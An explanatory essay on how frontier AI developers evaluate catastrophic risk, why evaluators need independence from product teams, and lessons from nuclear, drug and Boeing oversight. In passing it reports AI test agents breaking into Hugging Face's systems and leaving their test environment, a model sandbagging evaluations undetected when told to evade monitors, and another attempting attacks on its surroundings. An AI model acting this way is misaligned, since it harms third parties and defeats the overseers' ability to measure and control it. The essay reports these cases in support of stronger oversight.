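# Independent safety evaluation and board oversight of catastrophic risk at AI developers

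## How an AI developer decides to release a model

Independent safety evaluation and board oversight are two ways for an AI developer to check its own judgement about danger. They matter most at frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which train models at or near the limit of current capability. These companies examine their models for catastrophic risk, which covers the most severe harms from AI, such as mass-casualty weapons, large-scale cyberattack or loss of human control. They then decide whether to release each model, to whom, and with what protections.

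### Safety frameworks and danger thresholds

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses catastrophic risk and what it does when a model reaches a certain level of danger. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Eleven other companies have followed, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI. The frameworks began as voluntary documents, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later drew on them.

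A framework consists mostly of danger thresholds, which describe things a model could do, or could help a person do, that would make a catastrophe noticeably more likely. When a model crosses a threshold, even if it hasn't harmed anybody, the company must act, usually by adding safeguards or tightening security. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for each of three fields: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before releasing it. A model at the Critical level introduces an unprecedented danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready while it is still developing the model.

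In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find zero-days (flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about) at every level of severity in many well-defended critical systems, and build working attacks on them without human help. The second is that, given only a general goal, it can devise a new kind of attack on a well-defended target and carry it out from beginning to end.

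Developers that promise to control catastrophic risk disagree about how much harm counts as catastrophic. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to satisfy Californian and European rules, sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives no figure and refers to existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems.

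### From training to release

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a useful example because it was the first model the company rated Critical for cybersecurity and because OpenAI published a lot about the steps it took.

Research scientists and engineers first train the model on a very large body of data, then put it through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. At this stage a model may already be running code and using tools, so it can do damage long before release. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not one of those agents. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while its engineers secured the research environment, as it reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical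 capabilities* (2026). It also extended its automated monitoring of training runs. A top-priority alert now pages the safety, security and research teams, and the company expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The monitoring adds about a fifth to the computing needed for the work it covers.

Employees normally get a new model before customers do, often as an agent that writes and runs software for them. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI required Astra to pass alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, before giving it to a restricted group and then to more staff. (A system card is a developer's document setting out a model's test results and safeguards.) Practice on internal use varies. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a finding of acceptable risk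 before the external release of a model that could help outsiders mount a cyberattack, but not before its internal use. Google also requires such a finding for "high-risk" internal use when the concern is that the model might itself escape control or speed up AI research.

Safety evaluation overlaps with both of these stages. It covers testing and analysis of what a model can do, how it tends to behave and how well its safeguards hold. At OpenAI it starts with automated tests, and staff decide in advance which scores would be worrying. If the results leave doubt, specialists investigate further, for instance by attacking the model themselves or running laboratory studies. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because others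 may later find better ways to draw them out.

Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The score was hard to interpret because the model might have seen the answers in its training data, so OpenAI's staff built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days in the process. Experts then tested Astra against a well-defended browser and operating system, and it built working attacks on both. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed that Astra had.

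OpenAI itself reported a weakness in tests of this kind. When testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on an evaluation without the monitors detecting it. This hardly matters for the cyber rating, which rests on high scores, but it would matter a great deal if a model were judged safe because of low scores.

OpenAI's framework requires the company, at the Critical level, to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In August OpenAI took narrower measures. It paused the Astra work that fell short of its new security controls and held back its largest training run until 28 August, but let smaller-scale work continue. In 2025 it had expected to revise the framework before any of its models got this far, but on 18 August it still described a revision as future work. OpenAI itself decided whether the new controls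 met a Critical standard.

Safeguards are meant to protect against both malicious users and a model that takes harmful action unprompted. To counter malicious users, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more reliably. In a test with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first. To study harmful action by the model itself, OpenAI gave each model very hard tasks along with a tempting chance to attack the surrounding computer systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual safeguards off, tried this in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra in none. Astra's result is encouraging but limited. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that an absence of observed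 failures does not establish reliability across settings.

The findings then go to the people who decide whether to release the model. OpenAI's staff compile a Capabilities Report on what the model can do and a Safeguards Report on the protections and the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of staff from several parts of the company, reads both and can recommend release, more testing or stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the staff member responsible for carrying out the safety framework, make the decision. Google refers only to an "appropriate governance function". OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement that it might be Critical.

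Other teams take over once customers have the model. Automated monitors check what Astra does with its tools and can stop a task partway through, and staff are on call around the clock to deal with newly discovered jailbreaks. Incident-response teams contain failures, look for their causes and work out whether the law requires a report to the authorities. A serious incident or further training that changes what the model can do can reopen the risk assessment.

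### Boards, management and committees

Everyone described so far belongs to management, the executives and staff who run a company from day to day. The board of directors oversees them. It can replace the chief executive, settle the largest questions of strategy and change how the company organises its control of risk, but it does not run tests or normally approve each product. Some directors may also be executives. The rest, known as non-executive directors, work part-time, and Schuett (2023) points out in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* that they depend heavily on what the executives tell them.

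A board committee is a small group of directors who follow one subject on behalf of the full board. Many companies have an audit committee, made up mostly of non-executive members, and some also have a risk committee. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which oversees safety decisions. Besides its board, Anthropic has an unusual body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees elect a majority of the board and receive the company's risk reports. Google DeepMind is a subsidiary of Alphabet, whose board also oversees a search and advertising business.

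### The Three Lines Model

Between the engineer who trains a model and the director who hears about it lie several layers of staff with some responsibility for risk. The usual scheme for sorting them out is the Three Lines Model of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the auditors' professional body. It became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, above all in banking. The institute revised it in July 2026 and kept its core structure, according to Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*. Schuett worked out how an AI developer might fill each line:

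| Line | Task | Who does it at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| First | Does the work and manages the risks that come with it | Research and product teams, up to the chief scientist or chief technology officer |
| Second | Advises the first line, monitors it and challenges it | Risk management, legal and compliance teams, typically under a chief risk officer |
| Third | Checks the first two lines and reports to the board | Internal audit, under a chief audit executive |

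The first and second lines are part of management, while internal audit is separate from it. Internal audit makes no management decisions, and it reports to the board so that executives cannot easily soften its findings.

Safety evaluators do not fit neatly into one line. Schuett counts model evaluations among the first line's tools but expects the second line to provide expertise in running them. He places company lawyers in the first line if they have the power to decide and in the second if they only advise. By that test, OpenAI's SAG looks like a second-line body, because it makes recommendations and the chief executive decides. Schuett also names OpenAI's Preparedness team as a rare example of a dedicated risk management team at an AI lab. He warns that technical safety, ethics and policy teams could do second-line work but rarely see themselves as responsible for managing risk.

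In 2023 Schuett found no public sign that any leading AI company had adopted the three lines of defence model. The large technology companies had internal auditors, but they paid little attention to the risks of AI for society, and the smaller labs usually had none. The model is common elsewhere. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, three-quarters of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. However, Schuett could find no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. One criticism he lists is that the second line may see only what the first line chooses to show it.

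### Who produces the evidence

The company that profits from releasing a model also produces most of the evidence on the model's safety, and outsiders see little of it. OpenAI's staff run the tests, write the reports and judge the results. The company brings in outside evaluators when it decides that a model warrants them and suitable ones are available. Anthropic's experts draft its Risk Reports, which are regular public assessments of the danger from its models. The company may redact parts of them, for instance to protect trade secrets. Its policy requires an outside review only when a report is heavily redacted and the model is capable enough to automate AI research, or when the LTBT asks for one. Williams and Freund call this Anthropic "grading its own homework", though they also credit the reports with explaining the company's decisions in a way that no other frontier developer does.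 Outsiders also tend to get the evidence late. OpenAI published Astra's system card on the day it released the model, so most readers first saw the detailed results after the company had made its decision.

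## Why the people who ship a model should not be its only judges

Even if a developer produces the evidence on its own model, it can have different people build the model and judge it. Auditors call this separation of duties, which means that nobody both carries out an action and provides the only check on it. For example, a clerk who enters a payment does not also approve it. At a frontier developer, this applies to the product side, meaning the teams and executives whose success depends on launches, users and revenue. They may give their view on whether a model is safe to launch, but somebody else must also check the model's safety.

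An evaluator is independent if they can find and report bad news without losing pay, position, resources or access. This differs from separation, which only requires that the people who test a model are not the people who built it. A testing team that answers to the head of product is separate from the engineers but hardly independent. A wealthy founder who tests their own model has the opposite problem, since nobody can punish them for bad news but they are judging their own work.

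In peer review, a colleague with similar skills checks the work. Such a colleague is good at catching slips but often shares the team's deadline and its hopes for the model. Under outside regulation, a public authority does the checking. It has legal powers but usually knows less about the product than the company does. These arrangements can overlap, as at Boeing, where some employees certify aircraft on the regulator's behalf.

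### The argument and its premises

One reason to separate shipping a model from judging it is that launches are easy to measure and reward. Each has a date, a number of users and a revenue figure, and a company can tie bonuses and promotions to all of them.

Averted harm is much harder to reward because nobody sees it. When evaluators hold back a model, their colleagues see only a delay and no attack, whether the model was harmless or would have helped someone build a weapon.

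Economists have studied what this mismatch does to people's effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, modelled an employer whose worker divides their effort among several tasks. Suppose the employer can measure launch work but not careful testing. A bonus for launches then produces more launch work, but it also draws effort away from testing. In the simplest version of the model, the best bonus is proportional to

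B₁ − kB₂

where B₁ is the value to the company of an extra hour of launch work, B₂ is the value of an extra hour of testing, and k is the number of hours of testing that each extra hour of launch work displaces. If testing is worth twice as much per hour, and each hour of launch work displaces half an hour of it, the result is zero and the company should pay a flat salary. The model can therefore explain why employers pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output.

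Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer can also benefit from giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the hard-to-measure tasks to another, because it can then reward the first worker strongly without distorting the second one's effort. A separate evaluation team on fixed salaries roughly fits this description. However, the model assumes that the employer values testing correctly. Most of the damage from a catastrophe would fall on people outside the company, so a developer that considers only its own profits would set B₂ too low and underfund the evaluators wherever it placed them.

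People who gain from a particular answer tend to favour it in their judgements, often without knowing it. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore argued this about accountants in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002). Auditing involves many judgement calls, and an auditor who wants to keep a client tends to make them in the client's favour while sincerely feeling impartial. Threats of punishment have little effect on a bias that the person does not notice. Part of their evidence was an experiment in which professional auditors were more likely to approve the same accounts if they imagined that the client had hired them. Such experiments can show that the bias exists, but they are weaker evidence of how large it is in real audits.

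Safety evaluation involves the same kind of judgement calls. OpenAI's staff looked further into Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, but a team that badly wanted a lower danger rating could have attributed the score to leaked answers and stopped there, without anyone feeling dishonest.

The final premise, that a separate judge reduces the problem, is the least secure. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) models an organisation with a principal at the top, an agent who does the work and a supervisor who watches the agent. Its central point is that coalitions between members can greatly reduce both the supervisor's effort and the information that reaches the principal. The agent will give up as much as they stand to lose in order to keep a damaging finding quiet, so the principal must make honest reporting worth at least that much to the supervisor.

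Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguish a deal to misreport what the supervisor has found from an earlier deal in which the supervisor agrees not to look. Inside a company, the reward would rarely be cash, but it might be goodwill, a promotion or a place on the next big project. A deal not to look might take the form of a test plan that omits a test likely to reveal a problem.

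Separating evaluators from the product side on an organisation chart achieves little if the product side still controls what they stand to gain or lose. The danger of biased evaluations grows with the value of the launch, because the product side has more to offer evaluators and more to protect. An experiment in Gujarat, India, gives some support to the premise that incentives affect what evaluators report. Pollution auditors there reported more truthfully after the factories stopped choosing and paying them.

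### What pressure does to an all-clear

An invented example shows how much a small change in judgement can matter. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 new models are dangerous, and that evaluators clear 95 per cent of the safe ones. If the evaluators are careful, they also mistakenly clear 10 per cent of the dangerous ones. The risk left after an all-clear is the share of cleared models that are dangerous.

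| Who evaluates | Dangerous models cleared (of 100) | Safe models cleared (of 900) | Risk left after an all-clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful evaluators | 10 | 855 | 1.2% |
| Evaluators under pressure | 50 | 855 | 5.5% |
| Evaluators under pressure who clear every safe model | 50 | 900 | 5.3% |
| Two reviewers under pressure, with unrelated mistakes | 25 | 812 | 3.0% |

If pressure raises the share of dangerous models that wrongly pass from 10 to 50 per cent, a model that passes is more than four times as likely to be dangerous. Outsiders would struggle to notice, because the approval rate for all models rises only from 86.5 to 90.5 per cent, a change that a director could easily miss.

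Pressure would probably also lead to the release of more safe models, which explains some of its appeal. Compared with careful evaluation, the company in the third row avoids 45 needless delays but releases 40 additional dangerous models. That trade might be reasonable if the danger were a faulty shopping assistant, but it is terrible if the danger is a mass-casualty weapon.

In the last row, a model needs approval from two reviewers, each of whom still clears half of the dangerous models. The risk falls to 3.0 per cent if their mistakes are unrelated. But reviewers who share the same deadline and hopes may well miss the same models, and the risk then stays at about 5.5 per cent. Peer review inside a product team therefore gives less protection than the same number of independent reviewers would.

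### Rules for nuclear plants and drug factories

In other industries, the law separates the people who check safety work from the people who do it. In the United States, *Appendix B to Part 50* of the Code of Federal Regulations has governed quality assurance at nuclear power plants since 1970. It covers all the work that gives confidence that a plant's safety equipment will function, from design and purchasing to repairs. The staff who check this work must have enough authority and organisational freedom to identify problems, propose solutions and verify that colleagues have carried them out. They must report to a level of management that gives them "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations".

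The rule also covers individual tasks. Someone other than the original designer must verify a design, and someone other than the person who did a job must inspect it. Auditors must have no direct responsibility for the area they audit. But the design checker may come from the same organisation as the designer, and companies may organise their quality staff in various ways as long as those staff keep the required authority and freedom. The rule therefore requires that people not check their own work and that the checkers' reporting line be free from commercial pressure, but it does not require an outside body.

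Drug manufacturers must go further and give their checkers the power to decide. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibilities of quality control unit* requires each manufacturer to have a quality control unit with the authority to approve or reject ingredients, packaging, labels and finished drugs. A manager who wants to ship a doubtful batch therefore needs the unit's approval. The unit also reviews production records for errors and approves or rejects the procedures and specifications that affect a drug's quality. Its authority extends to drugs that another company makes under contract.

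Companies do not always comply. In one inspection finding that FDAnews published, someone outside the quality unit had reviewed and approved the manufacturing and quality control records for a batch of lidocaine cream, an anaesthetic, and had also released the batch. The company's written procedures did not mention the quality unit's authority to approve and reject batches. The inspectors objected because one person had been able to clear the batch alone, and nothing in the finding shows that the cream was defective.

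### Boeing's certifying staff

Boeing is the closest of these precedents to a frontier developer, because its staff judge a complex product made by their own employer. Since 2009 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, has delegated part of its certification work to a unit inside the company. More than 1,000 people in the unit approve designs, witness tests and inspect aircraft. While doing this work, they are legally distinct from Boeing and must act independently of it, but Boeing still employs and pays them.

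This arrangement had problems before the two 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. In a 2016 Boeing survey, nearly 40 per cent of 523 certifying employees perceived "potential undue pressure" from managers, according to a Reuters report carried by AviTrader. After the crashes, shareholders sued over the directors' oversight of safety, and Congress ordered an expert review. In 2021 Boeing moved administration of the unit away from its design engineers and business divisions.

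The review panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and conducted over 250 interviews for its February 2024 report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*. It concluded that the reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation but had not removed them, particularly where managers decided salaries and ranked staff for temporary layoff. Some unit members said that after they raised concerns about interference, their managers treated them differently or gave them new assignments they had not asked for.

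The reorganisation was not fully carried out. Some certifying engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. The company supervisor who controlled an engineer's pay and career could also take part in the annual audit of that engineer's certification work. Boeing gave the panel no measurements of whether its protections worked, so the panel inferred that the company was not actively monitoring them.

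Interference could also come from FAA managers. FAA staff told the panel that Boeing had sometimes reached agreements with these managers that overruled both the unit members and the FAA's own oversight team, without consulting either. This resembles Tirole's coalition, except that the company dealt with the supervisor's boss instead of the supervisor.

The FAA panel also examined executive pay, which shows the imbalance that Holmstrom and Milgrom describe. Product safety accounted for about 4 per cent of the 2022 annual bonus award, so executives could lose that entire component and keep nearly all of the award. A larger component would not necessarily solve the problem, because executives would then have a reason to improve whatever safety figure the company chose to measure.

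According to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024), the agency accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations. The FAA (2025) later disclosed that, around the time of the review, a Boeing employee outside the unit had pressed a member to sign off a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. The member had already determined that the aircraft did not comply with the standards. Having a separate unit meant that someone identified the problem, but it did not shield that person from pressure to approve the aircraft.

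Pressure does not always succeed. Flight Safety Foundation reported an earlier case, from February 2020, in which the FAA alleged that Boeing had interfered with the inspection of a 787-9. The FAA still found that the unit had done its job properly and made sure that aircraft were safe to operate before issuing certificates.

After the crashes, the FAA took back from Boeing the power to issue airworthiness certificates, the last approval before an aircraft enters service, for the 737 MAX. It did the same for the 787 in 2022 because of production problems. The Transportation Department's inspector general urged the FAA to set measurable criteria before returning these powers, according to a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee. Before renewing Boeing's wider delegation in May 2025, the FAA reviewed the company's policies against interference and the unit's ability to audit itself and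 complete projects independently. It saw improvement "in most areas", as quoted in AirlineGeeks' *FAA Renews Program Allowing Boeing to Carry Out Agency Tasks* (2025).

From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in alternating weeks. The FAA (2026) reported comparable production quality findings in both sets of weeks over eight months, and in July it let Boeing resume issuing all certificates for both types. This is useful evidence that in-house judges can match outside ones. But Boeing knew the FAA was comparing the two, and the FAA watched the factory closely throughout. The result shows what a separate internal unit can do under strong outside supervision, and it would be risky to assume that an unsupervised unit would do as well.

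### The case against separation

One objection is that separated evaluators lose touch with the technology. The engineers who trained a model know its quirks, and a distant team may not know which tests would expose them. Boeing's experience partly supports this objection. The FAA panel found that certifying engineers outside Washington state felt isolated, and that some unit members and other staff hesitated to discuss compliance with each other. It suggested that the lack of open discussion during design might be hampering the engineering. When unit members talked to the staff seeking approval, some people saw heated discussion as interference.

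The best reply is that builders should share information with evaluators but not control the verdict. They can explain how a model works, help evaluators draw out its abilities and point to weak spots. The Boeing panel took this approach when it recommended that certifying staff be able to mentor colleagues and help them prepare their evidence without undue influence. NASA's technical authority also tries to keep engineers close to the work but independent, by giving them a line of approval outside their project. Some information will probably still be lost, because people who fear being accused of meddling share less. A developer has to weigh that loss against the bias that separation removes.

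Builders may also stop feeling responsible once somebody else checks their work, and take more chances with a design if they expect the evaluators to catch any mistake. Under the nuclear rule, a company may delegate its quality assurance work to contractors but keeps responsibility for the programme. The Three Lines Model likewise leaves each risk with the people whose work creates it. Both assign responsibility formally, but neither can guarantee that an engineer under a deadline will feel it.

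The invented figures show roughly how careless builders would have to become to cancel the benefit of careful evaluation. If builders relied on careful evaluators so heavily that the share of dangerous models doubled from 10 to 20 per cent, the risk left after an all-clear would rise from 1.2 to about 2.6 per cent. That is still less than half the 5.5 per cent that remains when evaluators work under pressure. The share of dangerous models would have to reach about 36 per cent before the risk was the same under both arrangements. If the gap between the two kinds of evaluator were smaller, a smaller increase would cancel the benefit.

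The deepest objection is that safety has to be designed in, and a judge at the end of the process cannot add it. The FAA describes a safety management system as a tool for decision-makers, "not a traditional safety program separate and distinct from business and operational decision making". Boeing's history also supports this. On the 757 and 767, its specialists in human factors (how people interact with machines) worked closely with pilots and engineers to design the flight deck, and the FAA panel called the result the gold standard of its time. The specialists' influence later declined as Boeing reorganised, downsized and dispersed its staff.

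This is a good argument against putting all the safety staff in a separate building and consulting them only the week before launch, but a weaker one against separate judges, because a company can have both safety specialists among the builders and evaluators outside the team. Under the nuclear and drug rules, checkers start early, reviewing designs before construction and approving ingredients before production. An AI developer has a particular reason to do the same, since its models can cause harm during training and internal use. The harm to Hugging Face came before release, so an evaluation at release would have been too late to prevent it.

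### Where the comparison with mature industries fails

Mature industries developed their safety practices over decades, largely by learning from accidents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) points out that AI developers may not get this chance, because some of the possible harms are irreversible or global. Capabilities can also improve quickly and unpredictably, before anyone has built adequate safeguards.

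Evaluators of AI models also have less to check against. A nuclear inspector compares a weld with a written requirement, and a drug tester compares a batch with its specification, but an AI safety evaluator often has to decide what result would be acceptable. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 developers' safety frameworks and gave every one less than 25 per cent for defining how much risk the company would tolerate. A vague standard makes a separate evaluator more important, because it leaves more room for wishful judgement. It also makes that evaluator easier to argue down, because they may have only a worry to report and no broken rule to point to.

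The lessons about organisation probably transfer better than the technical ones. In the same study, the median score for governance was 20 per cent, but a company that matched the best of its peers on every governance criterion would have scored 75 per cent. A company that did the same for risk analysis would have scored only 39 per cent. One explanation the study suggests is that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while risk analysis for AI still needs new methods. The scores measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do.

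Boeing's certifying staff also have legal standing that an AI developer's evaluators lack. They act for a regulator, which can fine Boeing for interfering with them and revoke its delegated powers. Evaluators at an AI developer act for their employer and have only the authority it gives them.

A frontier model is also, by definition, close to the first of its kind, so the case for lighter checks is weaker than for a nuclear plant that repeats an earlier design. In July, the NRC (2026), the US nuclear regulator, proposed an optional and more flexible quality assurance framework. According to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a plant could use it only if it repeated an earlier design with no change to the safety equipment. The committee suggested that the regulator might reconsider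 this limit, but there is a clear reason for it, since a plant that copies a proven one needs less checking.

Finally, unlike a reactor part, an AI model might behave differently because someone is inspecting it. Stelling and colleagues list the concealment of dangerous capabilities among the features that set AI apart, and Astra could underperform undetected when instructed to evade monitoring. Separation protects the judgement of the person reading the results, but it doesn't prevent the model from distorting them. Evaluators therefore need better tests as well as more freedom.

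## What makes an evaluation team independent

A company can call any of its teams independent, so an outsider learns little from the label alone. Dividing independence into parts that someone could check separately is more useful.

| Part | What an independent team has | What its absence looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | A boss whom launches do not reward | The head of product can overrule a finding or change the team's priorities |
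| Budget and computing power | Staff and processors that other teams cannot take back | Evaluators queue for processors behind the next training run |
| Pay and promotion | Reviews by people outside the product side | A tester's bonus depends on shipping on time |
| Protection from dismissal | Clear rules, and an outside look at any dismissal | A tester loses their job after giving bad news, and colleagues cannot tell which rule they broke |
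| Access to models and data | The model that customers will get, and a version that doesn't refuse | Testers see only an early version, or only the finished product with its safeguards on |
| Time before launch | A launch date that moves if the tests are unfinished | Managers fix the date and testers do whatever fits |
| Control over wording | The last word on its own findings | An editor turns "we could not rule this out" into "we found no evidence of this" |

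The product side needs only one of these powers to influence a result, as at Boeing, where managers kept some say over the pay of certifying staff. Outsiders often learn about reporting lines and testing time, because companies announce reorganisations and staff talk to journalists, but they seldom learn about pay reviews or edits to a draft.

### Where the teams sit

OpenAI's evaluators now report to an executive who also runs research. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who has led the board's Safety and Security Committee, said about 200 people work on safety at the company. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, The Verge's running coverage of the legal fight over OpenAI, lists the teams he described. One handles evaluations and guardrails, and another, called Preparedness, handles the safety framework. Others work on alignment, the written rules for model behaviour,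 and investigations.

In July 2026 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Saachi Jain took over as interim head. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, OpenAI had now put its safety organisation under a research leader for the second time in less than two years.

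Chen argued in the memo that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. Critics replied that a safety team inside research has less power to delay or block a product than one that reports separately. Both may be right, but when a test overruns, the same executive now has to weigh finishing it against delaying the model. A lot depends on how OpenAI judges that executive's performance, because if late models count against the head of research and safety, the evaluators' boss has a stake in launching on time.

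Anthropic spreads the work more widely. Its Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in fields such as hacking and biology, belonged to the policy department until March 2026, when the company moved it into the Anthropic Institute, a new unit under the co-founder Jack Clark that studies AI's effects on society. The move distances the team somewhat from launches, but it may also introduce a different bias, since a unit that wants the public to take AI seriously has some reason to favor dramatic findings.

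Anthropic's alignment researchers do much of the testing of whether a model behaves as intended. In 2025 a separate internal group, the Alignment Stress-Testing team, reviewed the company's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Anthropic published the review alongside the report, which is good evidence that the reviewers controlled their own wording.

Google DeepMind's technical report *Gemini 1.5* (2024) distinguishes development evaluations, which help the builders improve a model, from assurance evaluations, which a group outside the model development team carries out for governance and review. The group keeps its test questions from the builders and gives them only high-level findings, so that they cannot simply train the model to pass. This strongly protects the tests themselves, but outsiders cannot tell from it who sets the group's pay or who can overrule its leader.

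### What happened to the Preparedness team

OpenAI created the Preparedness team in 2023 to work out whether its models could cause a catastrophe and to design protections. According to PCWPlus' Hungarian news report *Állítólag újabb biztonsági csapatot oszlatott fel az OpenAI*, the team covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of people, and AI that escapes control or improves itself.

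On 17 August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over its duties, with different people responsible for biological risk and for cyber risk. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI preparedness team* that nobody appeared to have lost their job.

OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, explaining that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risk and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Engadget corrected its earlier story and apologised for it in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026). The only change the article reported was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. According to The Verge's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team*, Scandinaro had joined from Anthropic in February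 and was moving to work on AI that improves itself. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when OpenAI issued its denial.

Both accounts say that senior researchers divide the work by subject, and neither names a new head of preparedness. They disagree about whether these researchers still form a team. The quality of the evaluations depends more on whether somebody has the time and authority to look across all the subjects. The agents that attacked Hugging Face combined skill at hacking with a willingness to leave their test environment, so a specialist in either problem might have underestimated the danger. According to OpenAI, Jain is responsible for combining the researchers' work, as well as for running the rest of safety.

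The Financial Times said OpenAI had described the change as "streamlining" before a stock-market listing, at a time when Sam Altman, the chief executive, wanted staff to drop "side quests" and focus on ChatGPT. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defended it on safety grounds. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* reported his argument that more capable models needed "more robust" safeguards and that the restructuring would bring research, safety, security and model development closer together. Brockman's argument is the better reason to reorganise evaluators, because streamlining could just as easily mean giving them fewer resources.

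Critics pointed partly to the timing of the reported break-up, which came only weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Constantin argued that no single team now had a complete view. One source told the Financial Times of "a bubbling sense of anxiety" that the company was not focused enough. Several people with safety or ethics roles had also left. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) named Heidecke, the ethics head Chloé Bakalar, the former mission alignment leader Joshua Achiam and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams. However, Gizmodo pointed out that there was no direct evidence that Heidecke's departure reflected a plan to trim safety procedures to speed up launches.

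Brockman later wrote that the attack showed OpenAI had "underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities" of its models, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*. Critics can take this as a reason to strengthen a specialist team, but OpenAI could equally say it shows that the old arrangement had just failed.

One piece of evidence favours the company. Astra's Critical rating came in the weeks after the reported break-up, so the reorganised evaluators could still deliver very unwelcome news. But Astra's hacking results left little room for argument, and a borderline result would be a harder test of the evaluators' independence.

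OpenAI has closed several teams of this sort. It dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, after both leaders left, and its AGI Readiness team that October. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company closed that team early in 2026 and moved its seven employees elsewhere. These groups were not mainly evaluators, and Kolter said that other teams had taken up some of the research of the first two. Still, a team that management can dissolve at any time is not secure, even if all its members stay employed.

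### Computing power, pay and job security

Superalignment also shows that a team can be promised a generous budget and receive little of it. OpenAI set up the team in 2023 to find ways of controlling AI more intelligent than people, and publicly promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then. About half a dozen sources told Fortune (2024) that the team never received what OpenAI had promised. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's share at around 1 or 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware.

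OpenAI had spread its computing pledge over four years, and the team lasted less than one. With no yearly schedule, an executive could turn down each request for processors and still say that the company was keeping its promise. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, wrote on leaving that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". An evaluation team needs a set amount of computing power for each quarter and someone outside research who compares it with actual use. Otherwise the team may have to run fewer attempts at each dangerous task, which will make the model look less capable than it is.

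Pay is harder to keep neutral because AI developers commonly pay their staff partly in shares, so an evaluator with no launch bonus may still gain a great deal from a successful launch. OpenAI has been preparing for a listing that could value it at around $1 trillion, according to CTech. A company could pay evaluators more in salary and less in shares, or make them wait longer before selling, so that a problem found after release would cost them too. Both methods would make their pay depend less on any single launch date, though they would still benefit from the company's success.

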